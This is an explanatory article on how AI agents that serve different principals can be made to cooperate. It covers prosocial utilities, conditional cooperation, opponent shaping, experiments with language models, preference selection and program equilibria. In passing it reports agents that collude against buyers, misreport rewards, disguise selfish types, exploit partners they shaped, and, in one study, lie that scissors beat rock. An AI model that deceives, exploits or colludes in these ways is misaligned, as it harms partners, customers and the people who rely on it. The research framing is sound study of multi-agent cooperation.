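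Now suppose the agents maximise the sellers' joint profit plus *v* times the buyers' gain. Charging $10 is worth 36, and charging $7 is worth 30 + 18*v*. The agents choose $7 if *v* is above 1/3, so they can give the sellers' profit much more weight than the buyers' gain and still not collude. If *v* is 1, the agents are indifferent to how the gains are divided. They would rate a price of $4 as highly as $7, because all ten buyers would still buy and the total gain would still be 48, even though the sellers would make nothing.

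Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people generally want firms to compete on price. They add that some AI safety proposals also rely on competition between AI systems, so cooperation could undermine those too. Standard game theory terms can obscure this problem. Apt and Schäfer, as is standard in the field, use "social welfare" to mean the sum of the players' payoffs. In their example of *Cournot competition*, where firms choose how much to produce, the "social optimum" has a higher price than the Nash equilibrium because the buyers are not players.

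They also prove that no finite weight on the firms' total profit makes that optimum an exact equilibrium. Near the optimum, a firm that produces slightly more barely lowers the total but noticeably raises its own profit. Agents that weight the total heavily would still come close to the optimum, so this result protects buyers very little.

A designer who gives an agent a Kantian preference also has to decide whose outcomes count. A seller's agent with a *k* above 5/6 that imagines only the two sellers acting alike would charge $10 whatever the other seller did. It might charge a different price if it also imagined being a buyer. In a simulated market with two sellers, though, the Kantian agents that Lu and colleagues trained set lower prices than the selfish ones. Inequity aversion requires a similar choice. Fehr and Schmidt could assume that people in a laboratory compare themselves with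 the other participants, but they say that outside the laboratory the relevant comparison group is ultimately an empirical question. A designer has to choose whether an agent compares its principal with a rival firm, with customers or with everyone the deal affects, and in an open-ended setting nobody can list everyone affected beforehand.

### Comparing and adding utilities

In the price example, a dollar to a seller counts the same as a dollar to a buyer. Most outcomes are not measured in dollars, and utilities have no natural unit or zero. Changing the scale of a principal's utilities does not change the principal's own preferences, but it may change what an agent does for someone else.

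Suppose the second delivery firm reports its payoffs on a scale twice as large, so that mutual sharing gives it 6 and mutual withholding 2. Nothing about the firms has changed, but the first firm's altruistic agent now shares at any *w* above 1/7 instead of 1/4. An agent with a *w* of 1/5 would therefore switch from withholding its records to sharing them.

An inequity-averse agent's choice also depends on where each firm sets the zero of its payoff scale. If the second firm adds 10 to all its payoffs, the first firm is behind in every outcome. The first firm's agent would then get a utility of 3 − 10α from mutual sharing and 4 − 6α from withholding while the other shares, so it would withhold however large its β was. Adding 10 would not change an altruist's choice, because it raises the value of every outcome equally.

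A Kantian agent avoids both problems in the delivery game because its formula contains only its own principal's payoffs. This advantage largely disappears when the agents have different roles, such as buyer and seller. To decide how both should behave, an agent that imagines having either role must weigh what it would gain as a buyer against what it would lose as a seller.

A common way to put agents' utilities on the same scale is to set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. But if one firm delivers blood to hospitals and another delivers tulips, this treats their worst outcomes as equally bad. It also requires knowing the best and worst outcomes, which nobody knows in an open-ended setting. Money provides a common unit, but an extra $100 usually matters more to a poor principal than to a rich one.

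The relative judgements that Conitzer recommends do not require choosing a unit, and an agent can use them to work out how many late parcels are as bad as one lost parcel. It cannot use them to work out whether one person's late parcel matters more than another's unless respondents make that judgement themselves.

An agent also has to find out what others stand to gain. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* notes that altruistic and inequity-averse rewards both require the other agents' rewards as an input. Those agents may have a reason to misreport them. Suppose an agent with a *w* of 1/10 can send a rival a file that is worth 3 to the rival, but its own firm loses 1 if it does. The rival's gain counts as 0.3 and the firm's loss as 0.9, so the agent keeps the file. If the rival claims the file is worth 10, the gain counts as 1 and the agent sends it.

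### How others can exploit an altruist

A selfish agent can exploit a cooperative one without lying. Suppose one delivery firm uses an altruistic agent with a *w* of 0.3 and the other uses a selfish one. The altruistic agent shares, the selfish agent withholds, and the firms get 0 and 4. After ten rounds the totals are 0 and 40, while two selfish agents would have earned 10 each. The altruistic agent's utility is 1.2 per round, more than the 1 it would get by withholding, so sharing is still its best choice. A Kantian agent with a *k* above 1/3 would do the same. Loke acknowledges this risk for robots disposed to cooperate, since others may fail to do so through malice or a fault.

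Altruists can exploit one another too. Alger and Weibull describe people who save too little for old age because they expect those who care about them to help. Everyone would be better off if those who care could commit not to help.

Altruism also weakens threats. Selfish agents that meet repeatedly can cooperate because each expects the other to withhold in future if it withholds now. An altruist finds it hard to carry out such a threat because it cares about the agent it would punish. In one repeated game about sharing goods, Alger and Weibull found that even a *w* of 1/10 raised by 40% the weight that players had to put on the future to sustain cooperation. Sustaining cooperation in that game was harder still for Kantian agents. But in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the delivery firms' payoffs, a *w* of 1/5 makes cooperation easier, because it reduces the temptation to withhold and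 still leaves the agent willing to punish.

A small change in the payoffs reverses that result. Suppose mutual withholding pays each firm only 0.5. An agent with a *w* of 1/5 gets 3.2 by withholding from a sharer and 3 by sharing, so it withholds. If the other agent withholds, it gets 0.8 by sharing and 0.5 by withholding, so it shares. This agent will exploit a cooperator, but it is too generous to punish a defector, so a threat to withhold forever after is no longer credible.

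A designer could instead make the agent's altruism conditional, for example by setting *w* to 0.3 until the other agent withholds something and to 0 from then on. Over ten rounds, a selfish counterpart would then get 4 + 9 × 1 = 13 by always withholding and 30 by always sharing. But the agent has to recognise when the other has withheld something, which can be unclear, as with the file that was complete but three months old.

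## How can agents find and recognise cooperation when no action is labelled cooperative?

An agent that cooperates only with cooperators must be able to recognise them. This is easy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where every move is labelled as cooperation or defection. *Tit-for-tat*, the strategy that Robert Axelrod's tournaments made famous, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. But an agent that receives a complete file of flood records that is three months old has no labelled move to copy. It needs some idea of how the two should act together and a way to judge whether its partner is doing its part.

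### Judging a partner by results

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed that an agent should judge its partner only by the rewards the agent itself receives. The method has four steps:

1. Train two policies in simulation, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from what an agent observes. Two agents learn by playing each other. To get the selfish policy, the designer rewards each for its own payoff. To get the cooperative policy, the designer rewards each for the sum of both payoffs.
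2. Run the policies against each other many times. This gives an estimate of what the agent earns when both cooperate (*C*) and when it cooperates with a selfish partner (*E*).
3. Set a threshold, *T* = (1 − α) × *C* + α × *E*, where α lies between 0 and 1. A higher α makes the agent more lenient.
4. In the real game, follow the cooperative policy while the agent's average reward is above *T*, and the selfish policy otherwise.

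In step 1, the agents work out which actions are cooperative, so nobody has to label them. The designer uses altruism in this step only to train the agents, and the finished agents stop cooperating when it no longer benefits them.

For the delivery firms, *C* is 3 and *E* is 0, so an α of 1/2 gives a threshold of 1.5. Suppose the agent shares in the first round, before it has an average, and its partner always withholds. The agent gets 0 and switches to withholding, which brings it 1 in every later round. Its average rises towards 1 but never reaches 1.5, so it never shares again.

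The agent keeps sharing for longer with a partner that has a good record. If the partner shares for ten rounds and then stops, the agent has collected 30, and its average takes ten more rounds to fall to 1.5. The partner can make up for this by sharing once while the agent is withholding. The agent then receives 4, its average rises to 34/21, or about 1.62, and it starts sharing again. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

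This strategy has two proven long-run guarantees. If the partner follows the cooperative policy, both players end up with the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner's conduct keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual selfishness. But a partner can gain by keeping the agent's average just above the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, a partner that shares in slightly more than half the rounds can do this, so the agent always shares and the partner earns nearly 3.5 per round instead of 3. With a threshold of 2.5, the partner would have to share in just over five rounds out of six and would earn about 3.17.

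When payoffs vary for reasons unrelated to the partner, a high threshold can make the agent mistake a partner that shares for one that withholds. Suppose the weather adds 3 to the firm's payoff in a random half of the rounds and subtracts 3 in the rest. Mutual sharing then brings 6 or 0, and sharing with a partner that withholds brings 3 or −3. A *false alarm* occurs when the agent's average payoff is at or below the threshold even though both have always shared. *Undetected defection* occurs when the average is above the threshold even though the partner has always withheld.

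| Rounds so far | False alarm, threshold 1.5 | Undetected defection, threshold 1.5 | False alarm, threshold 2.5 | Undetected defection, threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 19% | 19% | 50% | 3% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 18% | almost 0 |

The stricter agent catches defectors sooner, but after 30 rounds it would still flag nearly one in five honest partners as defectors. Peysakhovich and Lerer reduced this problem by letting the threshold change during the game. In one example, they based it on the reward that 90% of simulated cooperative games had exceeded by the same point in the game. This makes the agent lenient early on, when luck matters most.

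### Results or actions?

The main test was a game called Fishery, in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1. If an agent leaves it alone, it swims across the lake, matures, and is worth 3 to the other agent. Agents trained selfishly caught everything, while agents trained on the joint reward learned to leave the young fish. The conditional agents cooperated with cooperators and with one another, and they soon stopped leaving fish for selfish partners.

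When an agent can see its partner's moves, it can judge those instead. An earlier method by the same two researchers compares each move with what the cooperative policy would have done. If the move differs, the agent estimates how much the partner gained by it and adds the gain to a running total. When the total grows too large, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cancel the partner's gains. This takes much more computing, because the agent has to predict the consequences of every move that differs from the cooperative policy.

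Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the methods in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2, so both did best by gently hitting the ball back and forth. In a "risky" version, the other player lost 20 points with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, so the expected loss was the same.

| | Pong, judging results | Pong, judging actions | Risky Pong, judging results | Risky Pong, judging actions |
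|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward when playing a copy** | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| **Reward against a selfish partner, relative to being selfish too** | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| **Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish** | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler method did slightly better on every measure. In the risky version, losses were so rare that an agent judging by results often noticed selfish behaviour too late, and partners did better by being selfish. A delivery firm would face the same difficulty if its partner's carelessness with addresses led to a large fine only once every few years. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need both kinds of evidence.

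Their guarantees also assume that average rewards settle at a level that does not depend on how the game began. If new flood defences made everyone's flood records less valuable, mutual sharing might bring each firm only 1.4, and an agent with a threshold of 1.5 would wrongly conclude that its partner had stopped sharing. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that when a change affects both sides equally, the agent could compare its reward with its partner's, much as an inequity-averse agent does.

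### Why selfish learners drift into defection

The cooperative policy came from a simulation in which one designer trained both agents on their joint reward. Rival firms will more often train their agents separately, each on its own reward.

Suppose each delivery agent starts by sharing half the time, whatever happened before. If the first shares with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the first firm's expected payoff is 3*q* + 1 − *p*, which is 2 at the start. The first agent finds that lowering *p* to 0.4 raises this payoff to 2.1. The second agent learns the same thing and lowers *q* to 0.4, and each firm then gets 1.8. Each time an agent shares less, it raises its own firm's expected payoff if the other agent doesn't change, but as both keep doing this, each firm's payoff falls to 1.

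Repeated play could make sharing worthwhile, but only with a partner that responds to it. Suppose the first agent shares with probability *a* after the second has shared and with probability *b* after it has withheld. Sharing lowers the second agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 3(*a* − *b*). If it values both rounds equally, it gains by sharing when *a* − *b* is above 1/3. If both agents start out unresponsive, *a* − *b* is about 0, so neither has a reason to share, and neither discovers that responding to the other would increase its own payoff.

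In *opponent shaping*, an agent takes into account that its partner is also learning, and chooses its own conduct partly for what the partner will learn from it. The idea comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and *V*₁ the first agent's expected reward. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

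*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂)

as though θ₂ were fixed. A shaping agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change the partner is about to make in pursuit of its own reward. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can influence it. A delivery agent that widens the gap between *a* and *b* makes sharing more profitable for its partner, so the partner's next adjustment is towards sharing.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of shaping agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins on a grid, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of the first agent's colour. About 80% of the coins that shaping agents picked up were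 their own colour, while ordinary learners took coins of either colour. That share fell to about 60% when the shaping agents had to infer each other's policies from behaviour instead of reading them directly.

### Advantage Alignment

The original method is too expensive for language models, because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper one. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent would normally expect in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this sum instead:

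own advantage + *b* × (own past advantages, added up) × partner's advantage

where *b* sets the strength of the shaping and recent rounds count for more. Suppose sharing a file has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1.5 for its partner, and *b* is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the sum is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 1, and the agent becomes more likely to share. If they add up to −2, the sum is −2, and it becomes less likely to share. The agent thus learns to help a partner when things have gone well and to stop when they have gone badly, without anyone defining help.

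The method produced play close to tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Duque and colleagues also tried it in Commons Harvest, where seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit the others scores 1, their best agent from ten training runs scored 1.63, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. They also prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. The term therefore can't move two agents away from always withholding once they have settled on it, so the shaping has to start earlier.

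*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models. One of its games, Trust-and-Split, comes closer to an open-ended setting because the agents talk. In each round, each agent privately draws rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each agent sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to take. They do best jointly if they are honest about their hands and let whoever values the coins more take them all, but they have to discover this.

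Ordinary training on each agent's own reward led every model they tried to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents learned to tell the truth about their hands and then claim all the coins anyway. The rewards per round for versions of one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, were:

| Training | Against a copy | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
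| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on the joint reward did best among themselves and worst against a greedy agent. Those trained with Advantage Alignment did somewhat less well among themselves but avoided most of the loss against the greedy agent. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a fixed partner. The agent trained against OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, while the agent trained against the Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

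The training was unreliable. Two of eight runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs on another model, Olmo 3, broke down. Training also requires access to both agents' rewards, which rival firms may not want to share, although the finished agent doesn't need them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version for more than two agents, which sums the extra term over all the other agents.

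### Shaping a partner into being exploited

Opponent shaping does not require an agent to value its partner's welfare. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models to shape a partner that learned in the ordinary way. In the stag hunt, this helped both players coordinate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaping agent steered its partner into cooperating and then exploited that partner.

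Exploitation of this kind may lead learners to cooperate. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for when self-interested learners cooperate in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, and Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested it step by step in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. If an agent adapts to its partner, the partner can use *extortion*, making cooperation the agent's best reply while keeping the larger share. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating.

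Weis and colleagues found that ordinary training could produce cooperation if the partners varied enough. Their agents played half their games against another learner and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. The agents were not told which they were facing, so they had to work it out from the first rounds, and they learned to cooperate with one another. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers told them who the partner was or removed the fixed strategies. This is encouraging for language models, which already adapt within a conversation and have learned from many different people. But the test used small networks and a game with two labelled actions.

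Lee, Wang and colleagues (November 2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, had a computer search for the learning rule itself. The resulting agent sees only its own experience and payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the agent cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against an ordinary learner, the agent ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 93%. When the researchers replayed the games with the agent's final policy fixed from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore came from the way the agent's policy had changed over time, not from the final policy alone.

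In the Coin Game, the same search found nothing better than ordinary learning. Lee and colleagues also left Advantage Alignment out of their tournament because their version failed to reproduce the published results. The successes with language models therefore rest largely on the work of one laboratory in Montreal, to which both Duque and Piche belong.

### Hidden rules and unfamiliar partners

In most of these experiments, the agents trained and played under the same rules. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models can cooperate when they don't know the rules. Five agents share a map and can see others nearby, but they cannot talk. Each agent is told that only its own score counts.

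In the game OpenCleanup, agents score by eating apples, which grow only while a shared river is clean. To clean it, an agent must pick up two tools in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible sequences work, each on a different kind of waste, and the game assigns them at random, which gives about 58 million sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, an eaten apple grows back only if others still hang nearby. An apple's colour and ripeness determine its value and how fast it grows back, and these rules have about 60 million possible combinations. The map and rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps each, and the agents keep notes from one trial to the next.

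Even a willing agent therefore has to discover how to do its part. The eight models mostly managed this in OpenCleanup. Most teams took about 60 to 70 steps to clean their first piece of river in the first trial, and 10 to 25 in later trials. But discovery alone did not produce cooperation. In OpenHarvest, the agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both knew 76% of the apples' values by the end, but the Claude agents averaged 13.5 points each and the DeepSeek agents 8.9. The Claude agents more often waited until an apple was at its most valuable, and let the orchard regrow for longer. Even so, all teams, across all models, stripped their orchards bare before the trial ended.

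In OpenCleanup, fewer and fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. Counting the cleaners could not show whether the agents were dividing the labour sensibly or free-riding, so Guo and colleagues also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Teams running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept cleaning nearly as much and earned as much or more, which suggests that they had specialised. Teams running on GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models cleaned less and earned less.

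The agents could learn little about this from their own scores. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent cleaned 49 pieces of river and ate nothing, while a teammate ate 39 apples and cleaned nothing. If both had used Peysakhovich and Lerer's method, the cleaner would have stopped cleaning because its reward was low, and the eater would have seen nothing wrong. Neither could have set a reliable reward threshold, since that requires simulating mutual cooperation under rules that nobody has discovered yet.

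Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, the Claude agent kept cleaning even after it noticed that another agent never did. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, the Claude agent gave up on restraint, writing in its notes that "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile". The orchard disappeared as fast as it had for the other models.

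The payoffs probably explain much of the difference. In a separate test with GPT-6-Luna, an agent that cleaned alone among selfish agents earned more than the members of a fully selfish team, because without cleaning there were no apples. In the orchard, selfish agents always earned more than restrained ones, no matter how many others held back. These results are a first indication of how the models adapt, since each game had only three sets of rules.

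The agents in the orchard could punish one another by firing a beam that sent the target back to its starting point and froze it for 12 steps. The Claude agent tried this on the teammate that was stripping the most trees, and noted that one or two hits had not stopped it.

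## Would each principal choose a cooperative agent for itself?

In the river-cleaning game, the Claude agent kept cleaning alongside a teammate that never cleaned, and it earned far less than it had among copies of itself. A principal who expected that result might send a different agent. Everyone can be better off if every agent has a prosocial utility function, but each principal usually picks only its own agent, and the principal's payoff depends on which agents the others pick.

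Hadfield and Koh suggest studying this choice as a *preference selection game*. Principals first choose their agents' preferences, and then the agents interact. The principals choose based on material payoffs, because they have to live with the outcome regardless of how much utility their agents assign to it.

### Selfish, altruistic and conditional agents

Suppose each delivery firm can choose one of three agents. A selfish agent always withholds its records. An altruist with a *w* of 0.3 always shares them. A conditional cooperator shares with altruists and with other conditional cooperators, and withholds from selfish agents. If every agent's type is visible, the firms' payoffs are:

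| | Second firm: selfish | Second firm: altruist | Second firm: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First firm: selfish** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **First firm: altruist** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **First firm: conditional** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If the firms can choose only between selfish agents and altruists, the original Prisoner's Dilemma moves from the agents to the firms, so both firms choose selfish agents and get 1 each.

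Firms can escape this dilemma by choosing conditional cooperators. If both firms do, each gets 3, and a firm that switches to a selfish agent gets only 1, so neither gains by switching. Two selfish agents are also a Nash equilibrium, since a firm that switches alone still gets 1. But that firm loses nothing by switching, and it gets 3 once the other firm switches too.

Cooperation between conditional agents is vulnerable because an altruist does just as well among them. A firm might choose an altruist because it is easier to build. If a fraction *a* of the other firms' agents are altruists and the rest are conditional cooperators, a selfish agent earns 4*a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 + 3*a* on average. This exceeds the 3 that a cooperator earns once more than two thirds of those agents are altruists.

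Everything so far depends on the agents' types being visible. If a selfish agent can pass as a conditional cooperator, it gets 4 from a partner it fools, and the partner gets 0. Suppose the disguise works with probability *m*. The selfish agent's expected payoff against a conditional cooperator is then 4*m* + (1 − *m*) = 1 + 3*m*. This exceeds the 3 from mutual sharing if *m* is above 2/3, so a firm would gain by choosing the selfish agent. With these payoffs, recognition can therefore fail up to two-thirds of the time and still protect cooperation. If mutual sharing brought each firm only 2, a firm would gain by choosing the selfish agent whenever the disguise worked more than a third of the time.

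Agents have some ways to identify themselves. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard that requires an agent to publish an "Agent Card" listing its provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't yet certify how the agent will behave, and a principal could give private instructions to an agent whose card looks trustworthy.

### Visible contracts

Economists studied this problem with human delegates long before AI agents existed. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) considered a game in which principals choose contracts that everyone can see, and their agents then play. They showed that every *Pareto optimal* outcome can become the only equilibrium of this game, provided that the agents also play sensibly at every later stage. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual sharing between the delivery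 firms meets this condition, so visible contracts could in principle secure it.

Fershtman and colleagues used the example of firms that compete on quantity. A simple case also shows how visible preferences can leave the principals worse off. Suppose the price is 12 minus the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing. Two selfish agents produce 4 units each, and each firm earns 16.

Now the first firm openly adopts an agent that maximises the firm's own profit minus its rival's. This agent produces 6 units whatever the rival does. The rival's selfish agent does best to cut its output to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. The second firm can then do no better than keep its selfish agent. But either firm could have moved first, and if both adopt such aggressive agents at the same time, each produces 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. Milder aggression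 on both sides can last. If both agents maximise their own firm's profit minus a third of the rival's, neither principal gains by changing that weight. Each firm then produces 4.5 and earns 13.5, which is less than the 16 they earned with selfish agents. (Buyers gain, because the price falls from 4 to 3.)

The firms' choices differ because their agents respond differently to what they see in the other agent. A conditional cooperator rewards a partner's willingness to share, whereas a quantity-setting agent backs down when its rival is aggressive. Bargaining can resemble the second case. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often wants a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal. An agent that refuses anything below $70 out of $100 will get $70 from one that accepts any offer, but two such agents will reach no deal. People can choose an AI agent's preferences far more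 freely than a human negotiator's, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from trade.

### Which preferences survive

Principals do not have to reason any of this out, because firms whose agents earn more may grow faster and others may copy them. Biologists and economists study such processes with evolutionary models. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a version for preferences, now called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In their model, each individual acts on its own preferences, which may include altruism or envy, but only material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

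Alger and Weibull reviewed this research in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2019). Evolution favours selfish preferences only if preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that individuals with a rare preference almost never meet each other. If they meet more often, preferences with a Kantian component spread, as in Alger and Weibull's 2013 model. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, selfishness is unstable in virtually all games.

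Visibility matters so much because even a little of it lets a few conditional cooperators gain ground in a population of selfish delivery agents. They get 1 against selfish agents, like everyone else, and 3 when they meet and recognise each other. If they recognise each other in only a fraction *f* of their meetings, and withhold in the rest, they average 1 + 2*f* among themselves, which is more than 1 whenever *f* is above zero.

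Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found a similar effect in 2007. An equilibrium in which every player would lose by switching alone, such as mutual withholding, can become unstable even if players only rarely see a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, every equilibrium of this kind is stable, no matter how often the signal appears. A conditional cooperator that acted on such a signal would share with selfish agents nearly as often as with other conditional cooperators. A reliable certificate that only a few agents carry could therefore do more for cooperation than vague hints about all of them.

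### An AI that cannot defect

A principal can also make its intentions visible by choosing an agent that cannot defect. Ao and Wu modeled what would happen if people could do this. Their model has two kinds of people. Selfish people care only about material payoffs, while conditional cooperators also get satisfaction, *b*, from mutual cooperation. Nobody can see which kind another person is.

Each person chooses between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which does whatever its user would want. Two people meet at random, see which AI the other has chosen, and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The moral AI's constraint is therefore a *commitment*, a restriction on future conduct that others can rely on.

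With the delivery firms' payoffs and *b* = 2, a conditional cooperator values mutual sharing at 5. Without the moral AI, this person shares only if the probability that the other will share is at least 1/*b*, or 1/2. If only 40% of people are conditional cooperators, they all expect each other to withhold, so everyone withholds and gets 1.

The moral AI changes this in three steps:

1. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gains 4 on meeting another conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI, because mutual withholding (worth 1) becomes mutual sharing (worth 5). On meeting a selfish person, the adopter gets 0 instead of 1. If nobody else has adopted the AI, the expected gain is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, so adopting it is worthwhile.
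2. A conditional cooperator shares with users of the moral AI anyway, so they provide no further reason to adopt it. As more people adopt it, the gain shrinks. It reaches zero when conditional cooperators with unconstrained AIs make up 15% of the population, since 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 × 1.
3. Selfish people never adopt it, because they would give up the chance to take 4 from its users.

The average material payoffs, which leave out the extra satisfaction, are then:

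| | Share of population | Material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperators with the moral AI** | 25% | 1.2 |
| **Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI** | 15% | 1.5 |
| **Selfish people** | 60% | 1.75 |

Everyone earns more than the 1 they got before, but selfish people earn the most. If preferences with higher material payoffs spread, the conditional cooperators decline, and so does demand for the moral AI. When conditional cooperators make up 30% of the population, 12.5% of all people use it. When their share falls to 20%, nobody does. In general, with these payoffs, adoption stops when their share falls to 1/(3 + *b*).

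At that point everyone withholds again, both kinds of people earn 1, and selection stops. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, because everyone would have earned the same. The moral AI produces cooperation for a while and then leaves half as many conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu call this "self-liquidating". They compare it with Hendrycks's 2023 argument that AI systems with fewer moral constraints have a competitive advantage. In their model, the constraint benefits its users at first, but later loses out because its success changes the population.

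Ao and Wu then relaxed three of the assumptions.

If people see each other's AI only with probability ρ, the commitment is less useful, because a constraint that others can't see gives them no reason to share. In this example, when ρ is above 2/5, adoption stops when the share of conditional cooperators is 1/(5ρ). That share is 25% when ρ is 0.8, compared with 20% when everyone's AI is visible. Lower visibility therefore reduces cooperation early on but leaves more conditional cooperators at the end.

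A slightly leaky constraint has the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI lets its user choose freely one time in ten. Others still expect it to share often enough that they respond in kind, and its user can sometimes withhold. This makes the AI more attractive to adopt, and adoption continues until conditional cooperators have fallen to 18.75%. The result holds only for small leaks, below 25% with these payoffs.

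Letting people refuse to deal makes the greatest difference. There is then an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not. Selfish people adopt it too, because they would otherwise be shut out. Everyone gets 3, so selfish people no longer have an advantage. But equilibria that favour selfish people remain. If a refusal leaves each side with 0.5, such equilibria exist even when conditional cooperators make up only 10% to 17% of the population, a range in which nobody would adopt the moral AI without the option to refuse.

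The model contains no data on how people's preferences change, and in it, material success alone drives the change. Its basic version also leaves out an obvious product, an AI that shares only with AIs under the same commitment. The moral AI in the model shares with anyone, including people who will certainly withhold. The conditional AI would get 3 from its own kind and at least 1 from everyone else, so selfish people would also have a reason to adopt it. Its designer would have to let the agents check each other's commitments.

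### Agents that read each other's code

Software can make such checks possible because one program can read another's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by open-source AI, perhaps because donors demand transparency. Each fund has $10,000 left to give. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar. If both support work against global warming, each fund gets 40,000 units of value, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its own streets while the other fights warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and because the funds will have no money left afterward, they can't rely on repeated play to sustain cooperation.

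In a *program game*, each principal submits a program instead of an action. Each program reads the other's code and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no principal can gain by changing only its own program.

The simplest cooperative program shares if the other program is identical to it and withholds otherwise. If both delivery firms submit this program, both agents share and each firm gets 3. If only one firm submits it, that firm's agent withholds, so the other firm gets at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz generalised the idea in 2004, proving that program equilibria can achieve any payoffs that independent strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst.

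But the copy test is so fragile that two firms' programs withhold from each other if they differ by a single space, even though they would otherwise behave identically. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the two charities might need different code anyway, because each AI must know about its own fund's causes.

Some researchers have proposed programs that share if they can prove that the other program will share. These programs can cooperate even if their code differs. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) say in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

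It is easier to run the other program and see. If both programs simply did that, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution from 2019, the "ϵGroundedFairBot", works like this:

1. With a small probability, such as 1%, share at once.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and copy its choice.

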